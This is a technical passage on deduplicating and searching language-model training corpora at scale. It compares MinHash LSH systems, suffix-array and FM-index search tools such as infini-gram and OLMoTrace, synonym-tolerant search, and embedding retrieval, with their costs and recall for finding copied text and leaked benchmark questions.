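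Some developers deliberately leave near-duplicates in their training data. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a corpus deduplicated with MinHash separately within each Common Crawl snapshot, which left 20 trillion tokens. Its developers then tried several lighter methods across all snapshots, such as keeping one document per web address. These removed between 71.5% and 85% of the tokens, but none produced a better model, so the developers kept the remaining duplicates. Alrashed and Orabona treat a document's appearance in several independent corpora as a sign of quality. Developers can therefore ignore many near-duplicates if they only want a good model, but not if they have promised to remove every copy of a book.

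### One index for the whole corpus

LSH can also fit into memory if a program splits the search by band key instead of splitting the documents. Two documents become candidates when they share a band key, so finding candidates is a search for exact matches. Splitting by key keeps identical keys together and loses no candidates. Olmo 3's 12.7 billion documents, with 26 keys each, would have produced 330 billion keys, which at 8 bytes each take up 2.6 terabytes and fit on one disk. The program would also have to record which document each key came from, and then check the candidates.

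*PUFFER* (Yang, Aldape and Millidge, 2026) describes a working system of this kind from Zyphra, an AI company. The system uses 16 bands of 8 and stores the keys for each band in sorted lists on disk. When a new batch of documents arrives, it looks up their keys in the lists by binary search. It discards any document with a matching key, then adds the batch's keys as another sorted list. It occasionally merges lists because searching many short lists is slower than searching one long one.

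The index takes up 128 bytes per document. In a test with artificial keys, a single process indexed a billion documents in about 1.75 hours. Zyphra has used the system on more than 30 billion documents, compared with the 12.7 billion that Olmo 3's MinHash stage handled in shards. The keys for 30 billion documents would occupy about 3.8 terabytes.

PUFFER saves work by skipping the second check that the Olmo 3 team made. It discards a document if even one band matches, so a new document with a similarity of only 0.6 to an earlier one has a 24% chance of being discarded. This is acceptable for training data, where losing a page does little harm. In a search for copies of a particular work, someone would have to check the matches.

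The system can also remove a dataset, for example after a licence dispute, if it keeps a second copy of the keys. In a test on an index of ten billion keys, removing one batch took between 2 milliseconds and 6 minutes. Removing a dataset does not restore documents that the system had rejected as copies of the removed material, so a developer has to process the later batches again to recover them.

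### LSHBloom and Milvus

*LSHBloom* (2024) warns that deduplication at internet scale will be impossible if indexes become too large to store, read and write. To avoid this, it replaces the table of keys for each band with a Bloom filter. The paper estimates that the filters would need 32 terabytes for 100 billion documents, compared with 555 for an ordinary MinHash LSH index. Globus Labs, which developed LSHBloom, also reports a twelvefold gain in speed on its project page.

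At 128 bytes per document, PUFFER would take up 12.8 terabytes for the same 100 billion documents, even though it stores the keys in full. The *LSHBloom* estimate assumes an error rate of one in 100 billion, which requires a Bloom filter to use at least 53 bits per key. A complete key takes 64 bits, so the filter saves little space. Both systems save space mainly by abandoning the ordinary in-memory table, which took about 6,500 bytes per document in Yang and colleagues' tests and exceeded 900 gibibytes of memory before reaching 174 million documents.

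Yang and colleagues also timed PUFFER against LSHBloom and Milvus, a database for similarity search. In ten hours, LSHBloom indexed 600 million documents and Milvus indexed 187 million. The paper reports that PUFFER was 11 times as fast as LSHBloom and 35 times as fast as Milvus. A Bloom filter's size must be fixed in advance, and LSHBloom's false positives rose once the corpus outgrew the planned size. PUFFER's developers ran these tests of rival systems themselves, using artificial keys and shared storage, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

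All these timings exclude computing the signatures, which takes longer. With the standard software library the team used for comparison, computing 25 million signatures took about 10,500 seconds. At that rate, a billion would take 117 hours, compared with 1.75 hours for PUFFER's indexing. But each signature depends on only one document, so a developer can divide the work among any number of machines. A run on 2.5 billion real documents, from input files to cleaned output, took about five hours on eight machines. If that pace held, 12.7 billion documents would take about 25 hours.

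The real documents came from *Dolma 3 Pool*, the collection from which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) drew Olmo 3's final training mix. Its web pages had already been through the three stages of deduplication. Yang and colleagues ran part of the collection through PUFFER in 100 batches of 25 million documents. PUFFER discarded about 2% of the first batch, when there were no earlier batches to compare it with, and about 40% of the last batches.

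This does not prove that 40% of Olmo 3's data was missed near-duplicates. PUFFER's looser bands flag many pairs that the Olmo 3 settings usually would not, and PUFFER treats them all as duplicates without a second check. The level of duplicates within each batch stayed steady, so the increase came from matches with earlier batches, which a search confined to one part of the corpus would have missed.

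### Checking documents one at a time

PUFFER is designed for large batches. Bore and colleagues designed FOLD to check documents as they arrive, without the slowdown of scanning ever larger buckets. FOLD links each document in a graph to as many as 128 similar ones. To check a new document, it starts somewhere in the graph and keeps moving to documents more similar to the new one, so it examines only a few hundred even when the corpus is large.

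Graph search works badly with ordinary MinHash signatures. Most documents have almost nothing in common with the new one, so their scores tie and the search has no basis for choosing where to go next. On the 3 million pages, a graph of this kind found only 51% of the near-duplicates. FOLD converts each signature's 112 values into a row of 4,096 bits, setting one bit for each value. Unrelated values sometimes set the same bit, which breaks enough ties for the search to continue.

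At 30 million documents, FOLD found 94% to 97% of the near-duplicates that the IBM pipeline found. Since that pipeline had missed 8% in the brute-force test, FOLD's true recall may be closer to 90%. Its speed hardly changed as the corpus grew, and at 50 million pages it processed 574 documents a second, including the time to compute signatures. At that rate, the same machine would need 20 days for a billion documents and more than eight months for 12.7 billion. Memory would run out sooner. A similar graph that Yang and colleagues built as a stand-in for FOLD passed 900 gibibytes at 449 million documents. FOLD could suit a moderately sized corpus with a steady flow of new documents, but nobody has shown it working on billions of documents.

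### What the misses cost

Language models are more likely to memorize text that is repeated in their training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel reported in 2022 that models generated a passage that appeared ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. The same year, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorized passages about a tenth as often. Neither figure measures the effect of near-duplicates alone, because the first concerns exact repeats and the second comes from removing exact copies as well as near-duplicates. The Olmo 3 team broadly followed the MinHash procedure of Lee, Ippolito and colleagues.

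Near-duplicates probably have much of the same effect, since they contain long exact repeats. If the edits are evenly spaced, two documents at the 0.8 threshold still share runs of about 44 words. A page with 100 near-copies spread across 32 shards would remain in the corpus about 31 times, well within the range where repetition matters.

Duplicates are harder to find among scanned books, because two copies of the same text can have few shingles in common. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, built a corpus of Polish publications from 1800 to 1918 and used five-word shingles and 8 bands of 8 to remove duplicates. This removed only 418 of 298,102 documents. Kocur warns that a clean transcription and a machine-read scan of the same work are "invisible to literal shingles", partly because the scan keeps the old spelling.

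Scanning errors alone can prevent a search from finding a copy. Kocur measured errors in 0.68% of characters in legible passages. A shingle of five Polish words is about 34 characters long, so two independent scans would both reproduce it correctly about 63% of the time. The Jaccard similarity of the two scans would then be about 0.46, and a search with 8 bands of 8 hashes would flag the pair less than 2% of the time, even though a reader would notice only a few misprints per page.

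Jaccard similarity is also low when a long document contains a short one. If a 5,000-word page contains the whole of a 500-word article, the two have a similarity of at most 0.1, and such a pair would be selected as a candidate match about once in four billion with the Olmo 3 settings. Kocur tested for this separately by measuring how much of each held-out document also appeared in the training text. Of 2,944 documents that had passed the MinHash stage, 180 had at least half their content in the training text.

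## Full-text indexes over trillions of tokens

A full-text index finds a passage wherever it occurs, even a short article inside a long page, which MinHash almost always misses. It also gives the location of every occurrence, which a Bloom filter cannot do. It accepts strings of any length, so users don't have to choose a window size in advance.

The two main designs are the suffix array and the FM-index. Both depend on a sorted list of the text's suffixes. The FM-index compresses this list and takes longer to search.

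### Searching a sorted list of suffixes

A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end. Programs usually add an end marker, written here as $, which sorts before every letter. The word "banana" then has seven suffixes, which the table lists in alphabetical order.

| Row | Starting position | Suffix | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | $ | a |
| 2 | 6 | a$ | n |
| 3 | 4 | ana$ | n |
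| 4 | 2 | anana$ | b |
| 5 | 1 | banana$ | $ |
| 6 | 5 | na$ | a |
| 7 | 3 | nana$ | a |

The suffix array is the column of starting positions: 7, 6, 4, 2, 1, 5, 3. It does not need to store the suffixes, because a program can read each one from the original text.

Every occurrence of a string is the beginning of some suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. To find "ana", a program therefore only has to find the first and last rows that start with it. It first checks the middle row, row 4, which contains "anana$". This starts with "ana", so the first match is in row 4 or above. The program then checks row 2, the middle of the three rows above. Row 2 contains "a$", which sorts before "ana", so the first match must be below it. Row 3 starts with "ana", so it is the first match. A similar search finds that row 4 is the last. The string occurs twice, at positions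 4 and 2.

Each step of the search halves the number of rows left, so searching N rows takes about log₂ N steps, or about 40 for 1.4 trillion tokens. Doubling the corpus adds one step, and making it a thousand times larger adds about ten.

The same list helps with deduplication. All copies of a long string start in consecutive rows, so a program can find all repeated text by comparing each row with the next. The Olmo 3 team found its repeated strings this way.

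### Infini-gram

In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for four public corpora with a total of 5 trillion tokens. They wanted to revive an old kind of language model, which predicts the next word by counting what followed the same words in earlier text. Such models usually store a table of counts for short runs of tokens. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of five-token runs would take up 28 terabytes. The suffix array takes up 10 terabytes and can count runs of any length.

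The index uses seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for an entry in the suffix array. The index is therefore 3.5 times the size of the tokenized corpus. Two bytes can distinguish only 65,536 different tokens, so the tokenizer's vocabulary has to be smaller than that. Five bytes can number about 1.1 trillion byte positions, which limits each shard to roughly 500 billion two-byte tokens.

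Memory also limits index construction. Sorting the suffixes means jumping around in the text, so a whole shard has to fit in memory at once. Infini-gram's *Indexing Custom Datasets* recommends that a shard's text fill no more than 80% of memory. Liu and colleagues indexed RedPajama, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, in about two days on one machine with 128 processors and a tebibyte of memory. Searching needs much less memory because the index can stay on disk.

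The program searches every shard for the string and adds up the counts, so splitting the corpus into shards causes no missed matches, unlike in Olmo 3's MinHash stage. A developer who deletes a dataset from the corpus can index that dataset and subtract its counts, instead of rebuilding the index for everything that remains.

Liu and colleagues measured search times on a machine with eight processor cores. Counting a string in the Pile took 13 or 14 milliseconds, whether the string was 2 tokens long or 1,000. In RedPajama, which is nearly four times as large, it took 18 to 20 milliseconds. Length makes little difference because a disk delivers data in blocks of about 4 kilobytes, and fetching a block takes much longer than comparing the strings inside it.

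Anyone can search these indexes online. In an example from infini-gram's documentation page *API Endpoint*, the engine counts 2,349,754 occurrences of "University of Washington" in RedPajama in 0.73 milliseconds, excluding network delays. The page also describes two restrictions. The engine finds only matches that begin and end at token boundaries, so a search for "a" counts the token for the word, not every letter "a". And although searches for a single string are exhaustive, a search for two phrases near each other examines only a sample if either phrase has more than 50,000 matches.

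### How the FM-index compresses the list

Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini introduced the FM-index in 2000. It uses the last column of the banana table, which gives the letter before each suffix. Read from top to bottom, the column is "annb$aa", the Burrows–Wheeler transform of "banana". The transform contains the same letters as the text, sorted by what follows them, which tends to put identical letters together. In English, for example, the letter before "he" is very often a "t", so the rows starting with "he" produce long runs of that letter, which compress well.

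A program can search using this column alone. Sorting its letters gives the first letter of every row, so rows 2 to 4 start with "a", row 5 with "b", and rows 6 and 7 with "n". The program can also match each letter in the column to the row that starts with that same occurrence of the letter. The first "n" in the column is the "n" that starts row 6, and the second is the one that starts row 7, because in both places the "n"s are sorted by the text that follows them.

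To find "ana", the program works backwards from the last letter:

1. Rows 2 to 4 start with "a".
2. In those rows, the column contains "n", "n" and "b". The two n's are the first and second in the column, so they lead to the first and second rows starting with "n", which are rows 6 and 7. Both start with "na".
3. In rows 6 and 7, the column contains "a" and "a". These are the second and third a's in the column, so they lead to the second and third rows starting with "a", which are rows 3 and 4.

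The program got the same answer as before just by counting how many times a letter occurs above a given row, without using the text or the suffix array.

Reading the whole column for every count would be too slow, so the index stores it as a tree of bits, called a wavelet tree. At the top, one bit per letter records which of two groups the letter belongs to. Each group has its own row of bits that divides it again, until each group contains a single letter. Common letters have shorter paths through the tree, so they take fewer bits. For web text, the column takes about 2.1 bits per byte of text instead of 8, or 26% of the original size.

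The program still needs the suffix array to turn rows into positions, but it doesn't have to store every entry. Suppose it keeps every third entry in the banana example, for rows 1, 4 and 7. It can look up row 4 directly and get position 2. To find the position for row 3, which isn't stored, it steps back one letter in the text. Row 3 of the column contains the second "n", which leads to row 7, where the stored position is 3. The position for row 3 is one letter later, at 4.

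Storing fewer entries saves space but makes these walks longer. Retrieving text takes longer still, because the index does not store the original. The program has to rebuild each passage backwards, letter by letter, starting from a row it looks up in another sampled list, which gives the rows for certain positions in the text.

### Infini-gram mini

Biologists have long used the FM-index to search DNA sequences, but the largest collection of ordinary text anyone had previously indexed with it was 13.4 gigabytes. *INFINI-GRAM MINI* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used it to index 83 terabytes. The index was 44% of the size of the text, because it stored only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and every 64th entry of the inverse suffix array.

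Xu and colleagues spent most of their effort on building the index faster. On an 8.7-gigabyte file, the best existing software took 5,847 seconds and used 75 gigabytes of memory. They reduced this to 324 seconds and 24 gigabytes by spreading each step across many processors.

The 83 terabytes consist of the Pile, a filtered web corpus called DCLM-baseline and seven Common Crawl releases from January to July 2025. One machine with 128 virtual processors and 2 tebibytes of memory took 99 days to index them. Each of the 137 shards took at most about 19 hours, so 137 machines working in parallel could have finished in that time. An earlier version of the paper reports 46 terabytes, which matches the total without the last four crawls.

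Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte, would take 1,200 machine-days and 1,500 shards. This is a modest extrapolation from the 83 terabytes they indexed, which took 1.19 machine-days per terabyte, because the time grows in proportion to the number of shards. The work would take more than three years on one machine, 12 days on a hundred, or 19 hours on 1,500. Keeping up with new material is easier. Each 2025 crawl took 11 to 14 machine-days, so one machine could index a new crawl every month.

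Queries take longer than with a suffix array, as the table shows. The index was stored on solid-state disks in Google's cloud, and each time listed is an average of 100 queries.

| Query | Pile (1.3 TB, 2 shards) | January 2025 crawl (9.1 TB, 15 shards) | DCLM-baseline (16.7 TB, 25 shards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count a 10-byte string | 0.11 s | 0.35 s | 0.40 s |
| Count a 100-byte string | 0.70 s | 1.6 s | 2.9 s |
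| Count a 1,000-byte string | 4.8 s | 8.0 s | 25.5 s |
| Retrieve 100 bytes of text | 0.73 s | 1.3 s | 2.0 s |
| Retrieve 3,000 bytes of text | 1.9 s | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |

The original infini-gram takes 13 milliseconds to count a string of either 10 or 100 bytes in the Pile, so the compressed index is 8 times slower for the shorter string and 54 times slower for the longer one. Searching the compressed index takes longer for longer strings because each character is processed separately, with scattered reads from disk.

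Searching a larger corpus takes longer in practice because its index has more shards sharing the same disks, although in principle search time does not depend on corpus size. An index of all of Common Crawl would have 60 times as many shards as DCLM-baseline, and a single machine could take about 24 seconds to search them all for even a 10-byte string. Sixty machines, each with its own disks, would bring the time back to under half a second.

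The compressed index suits occasional searches better than checking every chatbot answer. Xu and colleagues look for leaked test questions by searching for a 50-character string starting at each word. Checking a 350-word answer this way would require about 350 searches. At 1.7 seconds each in DCLM-baseline, running them one after another would take about ten minutes.

The FM-index has one advantage for comparing texts from different sources. Infini-gram mini searches raw bytes instead of tokens, so it finds every occurrence of a string, and the user does not need to know which tokenizer the developer used. Matches must still be exact, including capitalization.

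### The price of a petabyte index

Storing an index of the internet with earlier methods would cost around $500,000 a month, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), which gives no breakdown. Xu and colleagues put a suffix array at six times the size of the text, so the $500,000 would probably pay for six petabytes of storage, or about $83 per terabyte a month. The table applies this implied rate to a petabyte of text. Actual prices depend on the provider and disk speed, and the machines that run the searches would cost extra.

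| Type of index | Size relative to text | Index for 1 PB of text | Storage per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix automaton | 29 | 29 PB | $2.4 million |
| Suffix array over bytes | 6 | 6 PB | $500,000 |
| Elasticsearch | about 2 | 2 PB | $170,000 |
| Suffix array over tokens | about 1.8 | 1.8 PB | $150,000 |
| FM-index | 0.44 | 440 TB | $37,000 |

Researchers have indexed 1.3 terabytes of text with a suffix automaton, a graph of all the strings in a text, and 35 terabytes with Elasticsearch, a commercial search engine.

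An estimate from DCLM-baseline puts the FM-index at about a quarter of the size of a suffix array over tokens, a smaller saving than its developers suggest. Xu and colleagues say their index is 7% of the size of a suffix array, and Liu's doctoral thesis, *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data* (2025), says it is 12 times smaller than the original infini-gram. But a suffix array needs six bytes of index per byte of text when it works on raw bytes, five for the position and one for the text. Infini-gram works on tokens, which cover almost four bytes of text each. DCLM-baseline has 4.34 trillion tokens, so infini-gram's index for it takes up about 30 terabytes, compared with 7.5 for the FM-index.

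A large company could afford the storage with either method. Storing an index of all of Common Crawl would cost about $440,000 a year ($37,000 a month), and the faster suffix array over tokens would cost about $1.8 million a year.

### OLMoTrace

A search of an index covers one string at a time, but someone checking a chatbot's answer doesn't know which strings to look up. *OLMOTRACE* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) solved this for the OLMo models, the predecessors of Olmo 3. A user reading a response can turn on OLMoTrace to highlight passages that occur word for word in the model's training data, then open the documents that contain them.

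For the largest of these models, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the system searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. This covers all the model's training data, including the examples used to teach it to follow instructions. The system works in five steps:

1. Starting from each word of the response, it finds the longest run of tokens that occurs anywhere in the training data. It drops any run that lies inside a longer one. A run cannot begin or end partway through a word, and it cannot continue past a full stop or line break.
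2. It keeps the runs that are least likely to occur by chance. To estimate this, it multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens in a run, which favours long runs with unusual words. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the response.
3. It retrieves up to ten excerpts from the training data for each remaining run. If there are more than ten matches, it picks ten at random.
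4. It merges overlapping runs into a single highlight and combines excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how relevant they are to the user's question and the model's response, using BM25, a standard score based on shared keywords. It shows the more relevant matches in brighter colours.

Only the first step is exhaustive, so text without a highlight may still occur in the training data. An average response in the team's tests had 458 tokens, from which the second step would keep 23 runs. The runs averaged 10.4 tokens, so together they would cover at most about 240 tokens, roughly half the response.

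The selection makes sense for a tool for exploring a model, since a list of every match would be full of common phrases. When Liu and colleagues ranked runs by rarity instead of length, the share of responses whose top document was relevant rose from 57% to 64%, as judged by another language model. A developer looking for copied text would want the full list from the first step, which the system has to compute anyway. They would also have to join neighbouring runs, because the rule about full stops splits a copied paragraph into sentences.

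### Finding the longest match with one lookup

The first step is the hardest because a 458-token response contains about 105,000 runs of tokens, and looking up each one would be too slow. Starting with a single token and adding one at a time until the match fails would still take many lookups for each starting point.

Liu and colleagues find the longest match from a given starting word with a single binary search. They search for all of the response from that word to the end. This long string almost never occurs in the training data, but the search still ends where the string would belong in the sorted list of suffixes. Because the list is sorted, the suffix just before or just after that place must begin with the longest match, and comparing both with the response gives the match's length.

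For example, suppose we search the banana table for "anab", a string from a response. The search ends between row 3, "ana$", and row 4, "anana$". Both rows begin with "ana", and any row that shared more with "anab" would sort closer to it, so the longest match is "ana".

A second lookup then finds every place the match occurs. It takes little extra time because the disk has just read most of the same data. According to Liu, the method reduces the number of lookups for a typical response from about 100,000 to about 500. The lookups are independent, so the system can run them in parallel.

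### Hardware and speed

OLMoTrace runs on a rented machine with 64 virtual processors, 256 gigabytes of memory and no graphics chips. Its index is stored on 40 terabytes of solid-state disks, which would cost about $3,300 a month at the rate estimated above. When Liu and colleagues tested the first three steps on 98 conversations, the steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per response.

The disks limit the speed. The corpus has 12 shards, and a binary search in each takes about 40 steps. Every step needs two reads, one for the entry in the suffix array and one for the text it points to, so each token of the response needs about 960 reads. The disks can perform 80,000 reads a second, so a response of 458 tokens should take about 5.5 seconds. The measured time is a little shorter, probably because the system skips tokens in the middle of words.

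At 4.46 seconds per response, one machine could check about 19,000 responses a day. Checking a million responses a day from a chatbot would take about 52 such machines, each with its own disks, compared with 1.2 million simultaneous scans in the brute-force estimate. The brute-force estimate was for a petabyte, but a binary search of a larger corpus adds only a few steps per shard, so the number of machines would grow mainly with the number of shards.

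The developers had to solve many practical problems to reach this speed. Liu's thesis describes servers that crashed because the operating system's records of the index filled the memory. Later, the indexes outgrew the 128 tebibytes that Linux allows a single program to address, and OLMoTrace reached the limit on how many threads a program can start. The developers worked around each problem, for example by using a larger server or reading files in a different way.

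### Exact search as routine work

A university and a non-profit institute built these systems, and other researchers now use them regularly. By October 2025, infini-gram had answered more than 800 million queries, and more than 5,000 people had used OLMoTrace. Other institutions can run the software themselves. The University of Graz's *A queryable corpus of (almost) all the news in the world* describes an infini-gram mini index of 1.36 billion news articles, where one query can count a phrase across ten years of news.

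Exhaustive exact search of a corpus with trillions of tokens is therefore routine for a research institute, and a company that trains large models has far more computing power. The largest indexes so far cover 83 terabytes, so the feasibility of indexing a petabyte is still an estimate, but doing so would require more machines but no new method.

These indexes also handle light editing better than fixed-window filters do. Changing every 50th token defeats a filter that matches 50-token windows, but a suffix array still finds the unchanged 49-token runs between the edits.

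Heavier editing leaves only short runs, which also occur in original writing. Liu, Min and colleagues compared new human-written text with the Pile after removing overlapping documents. At a typical point in the new text, the run of preceding tokens that also appeared in the corpus was six tokens long, and the average was about eight. A run of ten tokens is therefore weak evidence of copying, especially in a corpus more than ten times the size of the Pile. Finding a passage after someone has replaced most of its words requires a different kind of search, such as SoftMatcha 2, which also accepts words with similar meanings.

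## Searching for reworded text

An index of exact strings can find reworded text only if a program looks up every acceptable rewording separately. The bridge sentence has 14 words, so if a search allows each word to be the original or either of two synonyms, there are 3¹⁴, or about 4.8 million, versions to look up. With ten choices per word, there are 100 trillion. The number of versions grows exponentially with the length of the query, and even faster if the search also allows for added or missing words.

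A corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens contains at most 1.4 trillion different 14-word strings, so at least 98% of the 100 trillion versions can't occur in it. A search can therefore be much faster if it skips versions that aren't in the corpus.

### Pruning with the corpus

The search engine SoftMatcha uses word vectors to select rewordings. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, computed from the contexts in which a word appears. Words used in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and close to 0 if the words are largely unrelated.

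*SoftMatcha* (Deguchi, Kamoda et al., 2025) compared each word of a query with every word in the vocabulary, which is far smaller than the corpus, to find similar words. It then used an inverted index, which lists the positions of each word, to find places where these words appeared in the right order. This took less than 0.1 seconds on 3.4 billion words. But the lists lengthen as the corpus grows, and a trillion tokens would require about 20 terabytes of memory.

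Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, replaced the inverted index with a form of suffix array. They presented the system at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. It builds up a phrase one word at a time, as in this search for "olympics gold medal":

1. It lists everything in its dictionary that is similar enough to "olympics", such as "olympic" and "paralympics". It looks up each candidate in the corpus and drops those that never occur.
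2. It extends each survivor with words similar to "gold", which produces candidates such as "olympic silver", and again drops those that never occur.
3. It does the same with "medal". The phrases that remain are the results.

Dropping candidates early loses no matches, because a phrase can't occur in the corpus unless its opening words do. The search can therefore find every phrase in the corpus that meets a fixed threshold on its own similarity score, although in the team's tests it returned only the 20 best phrases.

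Pruning slows the exponential growth in lookups but doesn't stop it. Yoneda and colleagues found that each extra token multiplied the number of lookups by 2.3 on average, compared with 5.2 without pruning. At those rates, going from a 2-token to a 10-token query multiplies the lookups by about 800 with pruning and about half a million without it.

The score for a whole phrase depends mostly on its least similar word. If cᵢ is the cosine similarity between the i-th word of the query and the i-th word of the candidate, the score is

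s = 1 − log_β(1 + Σᵢ(β^(1−cᵢ) − 1)), with β = 10,000.

When only one word differs, the score s is that word's similarity, and each further difference lowers it a little. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the word similarities are 0.63 and 0.85 and the score is 0.62. Adding or dropping a word multiplies the score by a factor below 1, but close to 1 for words like "the".

### One disk read per lookup

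Even a pruned search needs many lookups, and each lookup in an ordinary suffix array takes about 40 steps, most of which read from disk. Yoneda and colleagues instead stored a sorted list of every 12-token string in the corpus and kept an evenly spaced sample of its entries in memory. The sample shows which small block of the list could contain the query. The program then reads that block from disk and searches it, so each lookup needs only one disk read.

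In a test of this method on FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of exact searches finished within 0.34 milliseconds, compared with 11.05 milliseconds for infini-gram on the same machine.

Writing out every 12-token string takes 29 bytes per token, or 40 terabytes. Much web text is duplicated, so storing repeated strings only once reduced the list from 40 to 5.6 terabytes and the complete index from 56 to 21.6 terabytes. Only the list needs fast disks, since the program uses the rest of the index just to display examples. Building the index took 54 hours on a machine with 128 virtual processors and a terabyte of memory.

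Searches that allowed rewording took 90 milliseconds at the median and 278 at the 95th percentile. These times depend on how much rewording the search accepts. When Yoneda and colleagues lowered the minimum score from 0.45 to 0.2 and asked for 80 phrases instead of 20, the median rose only to 127 milliseconds, but the 95th percentile rose to 5.7 seconds.

A 350-word answer contains 341 overlapping ten-word sequences. Searching for them one after another would take about 30 seconds at the median speed, and probably longer, because that median comes mostly from shorter queries (70% of the test queries had five tokens or fewer). This is too slow on one machine if a user is waiting, but the searches are independent and could run in parallel.

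### What exact search had missed

Yoneda and colleagues used the system to look for leaked test questions in FineWeb-Edu. They searched for every run of ten tokens in 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks. They flagged a question if at least 80% of its runs had a match that scored 0.6 or more.

Exact matching flagged 338 questions, and the soft search added 36. The team checked those 36 by hand and confirmed 29. For 18 of the 29, the corpus contained the question with small changes, such as an extra comma. For the other 11, it contained the same wording with different numbers. One benchmark question, for instance, is to find the larger of two numbers whose sum is 25 and whose difference is 11. A web page had the same question with 139 and 19, followed by the solution.

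The gain over exact search was therefore about 9%. Heavily reworded questions might be rare, or the system might be unable to find them, which its design makes plausible. It replaces single words with single words, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States". It also keeps the query's word order, so it would miss a reordered sentence. A query can have at most 12 tokens, because the index grows in proportion to that limit. The bridge sentence is longer than that, so a user would have to search for it in overlapping pieces.

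Word vectors also reflect how people use words, which depends only partly on meaning. Gold and silver medals appear in the same kinds of sentence, so "olympics silver medalist" scores 0.85 against "olympics gold medalist". In a German corpus, a search for "I love books, but" returned "I hate books" with a score of 0.54. Such matches might be useful to someone looking for copied text, as signs of a shared template, but they would be errors for someone checking whether two texts make the same claim.

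### Searching by meaning

No word-by-word search can find the semantic version of the bridge sentence, about cracking in a support that shut a crossing. Embedding search compares whole passages instead. A neural network converts each passage into an embedding, a single vector of perhaps 768 numbers. Developers train the network so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. To search, a program embeds the query and looks for the nearest vectors in the corpus.

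The vectors need a manageable amount of storage. Five trillion tokens, split into passages of 256 tokens, give about 20 billion vectors. A vector of 768 two-byte numbers takes up 1,536 bytes. Product quantization, a common compression method, reduces this to 64 bytes by cutting the vector into 64 pieces and replacing each piece with a one-byte code for the most similar entry in a table.

| Text | Passages | Full vectors | Compressed vectors |
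|---|---|---|---|
| 5 trillion tokens | 20 billion | 31 TB | 1.3 TB |
| 1 petabyte (about 260 trillion tokens) | 1 trillion | 1.5 PB | 64 TB |

The compressed vectors take up far less space than a full-text index of the same corpus, but they are much less precise. Each vector represents all 256 tokens of a passage, so one copied sentence in a passage about something else may barely change the vector. Shorter passages help, but they require proportionately more vectors. *InstructRetro* (2023), which describes a language model that looks up related text as it writes, split 1.2 trillion tokens into 19 billion passages of 64 tokens. It compressed each vector to 8 bytes, so the vectors fit in about 150 gigabytes, and a query took about 0.1 seconds.

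Producing the vectors costs more than storing them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) embedded 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data with an 8-billion-parameter model. This took about two days on eight H100 graphics chips, or 384 chip-hours. Five trillion tokens are about 19 terabytes of text, which at that rate would take 28,000 chip-hours, or about $70,000 at $2.50 per chip-hour. However, the dataset sizes listed in the paper add up to only about 67 gigabytes. If the run covered only that amount, the estimate rises to around $270,000.

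Embedding a petabyte of text would cost between $4 million and $14 million on the same assumptions. The cost falls roughly in proportion to the size of the embedding model, so using one with 0.6 billion parameters would cost around $1 million or less per petabyte. The developer only has to compute all the vectors again if it changes the embedding model.

### Approximate search and its recall

A program can compare a query with every vector in the collection. *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore* (2024) describes a system that does this with the vectors divided into shards. Searching 20 billion full vectors requires reading 31 terabytes. This takes 52 minutes on one machine that reads 10 gigabytes a second, or about half a minute on a hundred such machines. Thousands of queries can share one pass, so the method suits an overnight check better than a live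 one.

Live systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which examines only a small part of the collection. Some divide the vectors into clusters and search only the clusters closest to the query. Others search a graph of linked vectors, as FOLD does with MinHash signatures. A disk-based version of graph search keeps compressed vectors in memory to estimate which links are worth following, and reads the full vectors from disk only for those.

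These systems reached the size of a training corpus years ago. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) reports querying a database of 2 trillion tokens in 10 milliseconds. *DistributedANN* (Adams, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph of 50 billion vectors on more than a thousand machines, with a median query time of 26 milliseconds. It handles over 100,000 queries a second, or 8.6 billion a day. A chatbot that gave a million answers a day would need only a few million queries. According to Microsoft's page on *DistributedANN*, the system now serves the Bing search engine.

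The largest example in *The Faiss library* (2024), a paper on widely used vector search software, is an index of 1.5 trillion vectors, more than the trillion passages in a petabyte of text. The index takes up 83 tebibytes, and a query takes about a second. However, each vector had only 144 numbers before compression, and the description of the example includes no figure for recall.

For this kind of search, recall is the share of the truly nearest vectors that the program returns. *Disk-Resident Graph ANN Search* (2026), an evaluation of disk-based systems, describes recall of 0.9 or more as a common target. *Passing the Baton* (Dang, Landrum and Birman, 2025) reports recall of 0.95 on a billion vectors spread over ten servers, with an average query time below 3 milliseconds. *DeepResearchGym* (2025), a test environment for AI research assistants, compared approximate with exact search on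 a web-scale index and found the approximate results nearly as good.

A recall of 0.95 means that a search for the 100 nearest passages misses five of them on average. The output doesn't show which five, and the number may be higher for an unusual query. Search engines can accept this because another page usually serves the reader equally well, but in a search for copies of a particular article, the missing passage may be the only copy. Raising the recall requires examining more vectors, and only comparing the query with every vector guarantees that none are missed.

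### Nearest is not the same as reworded

Even a full comparison finds only the nearest vectors, and the passages they represent may not be duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues compared every question in several benchmarks with every passage they had embedded. They then had a language model judge whether the closest passages were semantic duplicates, which they defined as training examples that teach a model enough to solve the test question.

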